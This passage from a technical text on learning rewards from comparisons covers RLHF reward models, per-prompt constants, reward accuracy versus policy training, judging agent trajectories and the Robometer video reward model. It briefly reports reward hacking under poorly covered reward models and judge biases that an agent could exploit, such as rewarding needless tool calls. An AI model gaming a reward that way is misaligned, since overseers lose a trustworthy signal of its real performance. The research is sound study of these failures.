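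The samples can bound how badly a policy might do. In the three-trajectory example, suppose the labels contain no mistakes, the weights have length 1, and all directions were equally likely beforehand. Across the rewards that fit the labels, the new behaviour (8, 10) scores 0.3 points more than C on average and beats it 52 per cent of the time. But in the worst 5 per cent of cases it scores at least 5.3 points less. A planner that maximises the average reward would choose the new behaviour, while a cautious user would keep C. The calculation needs only the feature totals of the two behaviours, so someone can check a finished policy without training another.

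Such a bound holds with a probability calculated under the model. It can't account for omitted features, and it is overconfident if 66 pairs from one ranking are treated as independent evidence. Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method and Kim and colleagues' feasible sets also allow for many rewards, but neither assigns a probability to each one.

| Method | Data | Use of a planner | Guarantee, under its assumptions |
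|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Demonstrations | After every revision of the reward | Matches the demonstrator's feature totals |
| Comparisons during training | Human labels on new clips | Throughout, alongside the reward | None for neural networks |
| Rank-game | Expert recordings, optional rankings | Throughout | Bounded gap to the expert |
| FILTER | Demonstrations and a simulator with resets | Every round, partly from expert states | Gap to the expert grows at most quadratically with task length |
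| T-REX | Ranked trajectories | Once, after fitting | Bounded error on compared pairs for linear rewards |
| Bayesian REX | Ranked trajectories and features | None while sampling rewards | Probabilistic bound on a policy's return |
| Structured classification | Expert actions and feature totals | Once, after fitting | Expert is nearly optimal under the learned reward |
| Classifier and regressions | Transitions and a reference reward | None to recover the reward | Bounded error in the reward |
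| Contrastive preference learning | Segments compared by regret | None | Optimal policy with unlimited labels |
| DPO | Compared responses and a reference model | None | Optimal policy with unlimited labels, if the model can represent it |

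## Use in language models and robots

Developers of language models also fit a reward to comparisons and then train a policy on it, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The prompt is the initial state, each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and the response is the trajectory. The state after each token is the text so far, so each action has only one possible outcome. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The classifier trained on these choices is called the reward model.

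### One score for a whole response

The usual loss, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) give in *RewardBench 2*, is the same as T-REX's except that the network computes a single score *r*(*x*, *y*) for the whole response *y* to a prompt *x*, instead of adding up a reward for each state.

Scoring the whole trajectory at once, instead of summing rewards over its states, removes the assumption that rewards are additive. No additive reward on the state "ringing" could make a robot ring a doorbell exactly once, but a network that takes the whole trajectory as input can count the rings. Similarly, a reward model can favour an essay that states its conclusion once over essays that omit it or repeat it. However, the model doesn't learn which tokens raised or lowered the score. If a 300-word answer loses a comparison because of one wrong date, the whole answer gets the lower score, and reinforcement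 learning has to try many variations to identify the date as the cause.

*PAIR* (2026) takes the opposite approach for language models that act over several turns. It estimates the probability that each step is correct, then rewards the step based on how that estimate compares with the trajectory's average.

### The constant for each prompt

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves that if raters only compare answers to the same prompt *x*, adding any number *c*(*x*) to the scores of all answers to that prompt leaves a reward model's loss unchanged. For example, suppose two answers to an easy question deserve ratings of 4 and 3, and two answers to a hard question deserve 1 and 0. A reward model that scores the first pair 1 and 0 and the second pair 5 and 4 fits the raters' choices equally well, because the gap within each pair is still 1. This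 is potential shaping again, with a separate potential for each starting state because nobody compares trajectories from different starting states.

The constant makes no difference when a system picks the best of several responses to one prompt. It doesn't change the best policy either, because a language model can't choose its prompts, so the constant adds the same amount to every policy's expected reward. It does matter when developers use a reward model to filter training data by keeping the highest-scoring responses across many prompts. In the example, keeping the top half under the second set of scores would keep the two bad answers instead of the two good ones.

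In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much a prompt's average reward score matters when responses to different prompts are compared. They took 378 prompts with four responses each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30 per cent of responses across all prompts that a reward model scored highest. With six reward models, the selected responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then estimated each prompt's average score from separate responses and subtracted it. This left the order within every prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the selection by 0.07 to 0.33 points. In the worst case, half the selected responses changed, and the new ones averaged 2.65, compared with 3.31 for those they replaced.

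Three of the six models, including the one that lost most, were trained on pairwise comparisons, with a loss that does not determine the constant. The constant is not arbitrary in practice, because these models' scores still carried useful information about which prompts had good responses, presumably because the network applies the same features to every prompt.

Ratings can determine it. In a controlled test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with each prompt's correct average rating as a target, with the averages shuffled between prompts, or without any such target. For the larger of two model sizes, the correct averages improved the selection by 0.12 points over no target, with an improvement in all five pairs of training runs. But the model without the target was slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt (76.1 against 75.3 per cent), so choosing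 by the usual accuracy test would have given the worse model for filtering. It is not yet known whether better filtering leads to a better language model. A preliminary fine-tuning comparison found no difference between data selected with and without the subtraction.

### When preserving the order is enough

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* argues that a learned reward only needs to rank responses in the right order. This is exactly true for best-of-*N* sampling, which generates *N* responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If the learned reward is a strictly increasing function of the true one, the same response scores highest under both, however distorted the gaps between scores are.

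A simpler classifier treats the two responses in each comparison as separate examples, one labelled a winner and the other a loser, and learns to predict the label from a single response. The predicted log-odds of winning is the response's score. Any standard classifier will work, including decision trees, because the method doesn't need a network that processes pairs.

The paper compares the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets, each time choosing the best of 500 responses. The separate-response classifier generally did better, and its performance fell less as labels became noisier. The Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. The comparisons were controlled, but other reward models replaced the human raters and also graded the results. The simulated errors followed the Bradley–Terry curve, so the runs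 did not include the biases that real raters share.

If the simpler classifier learns from random pairs of responses to the same prompt, the responses' average chance of winning is one half for every prompt, whether they are all good or all bad. The scores for each prompt therefore centre near zero, which is similar to the effect of the subtraction that made filtering worse in *Poolwise*.

Comparing responses to different prompts would avoid this, and in the paper's experiments it also improved best-of-500 selection. The benefit was largest when responses to the same prompt were of similar quality. A simulated rater labels only about 67 per cent of pairs correctly when the responses' scores are normally distributed with a spread equal to the rater's noise scale. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in score, so the labels contain fewer errors. But a person may find it odd to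 judge whether a recipe is better than a proof. Simulated raters can make such comparisons, but if they had learned from same-prompt pairs, their judgements across prompts would depend on the undetermined constants.

### Training a policy needs more than the right order

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) confirms that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-*N* sampling, but proves that it can be a very poor reward for reinforcement learning. Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind for language models, make a response more likely if it scores above the policy's average. If the policy's likely responses all score nearly the same, each update is tiny. The time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount has a lower bound proportional to the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor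 of 1,000 raises the bound tenfold. Rescaling the reward doesn't help if the large differences in reward are between responses that the policy hardly ever produces.

To test this, Razin and colleagues treated one large reward model as the true reward and trained five others on its labels. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true scores without changing their order. A language model with 2.8 billion parameters improved much more slowly with this perfectly accurate reward than with less accurate ones, which correctly ranked 59 to 66 per cent of pairs of its own responses. In the first few passes over the data, a learned reward could work better than the true one, as had happened with offline algorithms on simulated robots. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner when the model trained on learned rewards, and sometimes fell.

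After one pass, the improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the scores and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation comes from a handful of reward models, one of them built to be accurate and slow, so it does not mean that accuracy is harmful. A combination of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

The training data's coverage of the policy's responses also mattered. The reward model trained on no responses from the policy ranked 76 per cent of pairs correctly in the standard dataset but only 59 per cent of pairs that the policy generated. Razin and colleagues found that training a policy with such reward models worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, where the learned reward rises while the true reward falls.

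### How well accuracy predicts the trained model

RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model can pick the one right response out of four, so guessing scores 25 per cent on most of its 1,865 prompts. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the scores of 113 reward models and how well each one chose among 16 responses in seven other tests. A strong correlation is to be expected, because picking the best of four responses is almost the same task as picking the best of 16.

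The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model separately with each of 17 reward models. Its average score before this training was 54.1. Poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought it to about 60, the same level that direct preference optimisation reached on the same kind of data. Some reward models with top scores barely helped, because they came from a different base model than the policy or had learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should use the best reward model's recipe on their own base model instead of downloading that reward model.

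*R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. It reports correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 between their accuracy and results after RLHF. On one dataset, all the models scored between 73 and 76 per cent, and such a narrow range would weaken any correlation. A stricter score, which also checks the reasons, had a correlation of 0.947 on the same dataset. This is promising, but the result comes from the score's developers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that its own benchmark predicts policy quality better than others do.

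One problem with accuracy is that it counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some errors do not harm policy-gradient training and some help it. Across three families of language models, versions of accuracy that weight errors by their harm usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

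### Ranking what agents do

A language model that acts as an agent produces trajectories in the original sense, in which tool calls are interleaved with results and messages from the user. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,171 pairs of such trajectories, the longest of which ran to 64 turns, and tested how often reward models and general language models could identify the better one in each pair. A panel of language models supplied the labels, and two people who independently judged 291 of the pairs agreed well with each other.

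The best judge, a general language model, averaged 70 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. The best conventional reward model, with 70 billion parameters, reached 69 per cent. Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens, but several judges did worse than chance above 32,000. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better. The study tests only ranking and does not train any agents on the scores.

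The errors followed patterns that an agent could exploit. Judges preferred trajectories with unnecessary tool calls over direct answers, and gave credit for repeating a failed call unchanged. When the user changed a request halfway through, weak judges often favoured the agent that completed the original request.

Safety cases were harder for conventional reward models, which scored between 49 and 59 per cent, while the best general model reached 85. In these cases, the worst unsafe episode decided the label. A sum of step rewards can't express this rule, because enough harmless steps would outweigh a harmful one. A reward model that scores the whole trajectory without summing step rewards could learn the rule but might not, since judges in practice often overlooked a final violation after a long run of helpful turns.

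### Rewards from videos of robots

*Robometer* applies comparisons to video on a much larger scale than T-REX did. Its dataset has more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from people, including many failed attempts. The reward model starts from a vision-language model with four billion parameters, which reads an instruction and eight frames of video. Nobody had to compare the videos by hand, because the developers made the ranked pairs in three ways:

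- a successful attempt ranks above a failed or less complete attempt at the same task;
- a video of the requested task ranks above a video of another task;
- a video played forwards ranks above a version in which part of it runs backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work.

Unlike T-REX's classifier, Robometer's processes both videos together, so it does not yield a reward. The reward is a separate output that estimates progress. In successful demonstrations, the target for this output is the share of the video that has elapsed. The comparisons help indirectly, by training the part of the network that both outputs share.

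A model that learns only from elapsed time may simply give later moments higher rewards. The developers tested this by training versions of the model with and without comparisons, then evaluating them on 976 new recordings from three institutions. Both measures in the table are correlations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Training | Progress against time in successful videos | Ranking of failed, partial and successful attempts |
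|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The same, plus failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| The same, in a smaller network without pretraining | 0.51 | 0.01 |

A model trained only on progress tracks progress in successful videos almost perfectly but is poor at telling success from failure, which a robot in training needs it to do. Adding recordings of failures improves the ranking, and so does adding comparisons. On two simulated tasks, with five training runs each, the version trained on both also taught a policy faster than the others. This is the best evidence that the comparisons help, because the rest of the method stayed the same.

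The developers then used the finished reward model to train a physical robot arm. The arm started with a general-purpose policy that succeeded in 20 per cent of attempts. After at most 45 minutes of reinforcement learning with estimated progress as the reward, it succeeded in 85 per cent. On a task with two stages, success rose from 20 to 70 per cent. The reward model was also used to determine when each attempt was over, so a person only had to put the objects back.

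RoboReward, a competing method that rates progress from 1 to 5, reached 55 per cent on the first task and stayed at 20 per cent on the second. Each policy had 20 trials, so the first-task results were 17 successes with Robometer and 11 with RoboReward. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 12. The difference on the second task is unlikely to be due to chance. In another test, a different robot arm learned two tasks from a fixed mixture of good and bad recordings. Robometer's rewards gave 2.4 times the success rate of the best alternative, with each method using the best of three discount factors.

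Robometer's own developers ran all these trials on physical robots and provided the explanation for RoboReward's failure. They report that RoboReward often gave full marks for an unrelated task, such as picking up the wrong object. But Luo and colleagues found a similar fault in Robometer in an independent test with drawers, so using pairs that contrast one task with another evidently did not remove the problem.

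The developers also say that eight frames can miss a brief but decisive event in a long task, and that the training data may lack rare kinds of failure. They add that the model has no information about force or grip, so it can't penalise a loose grasp until the object visibly slips.
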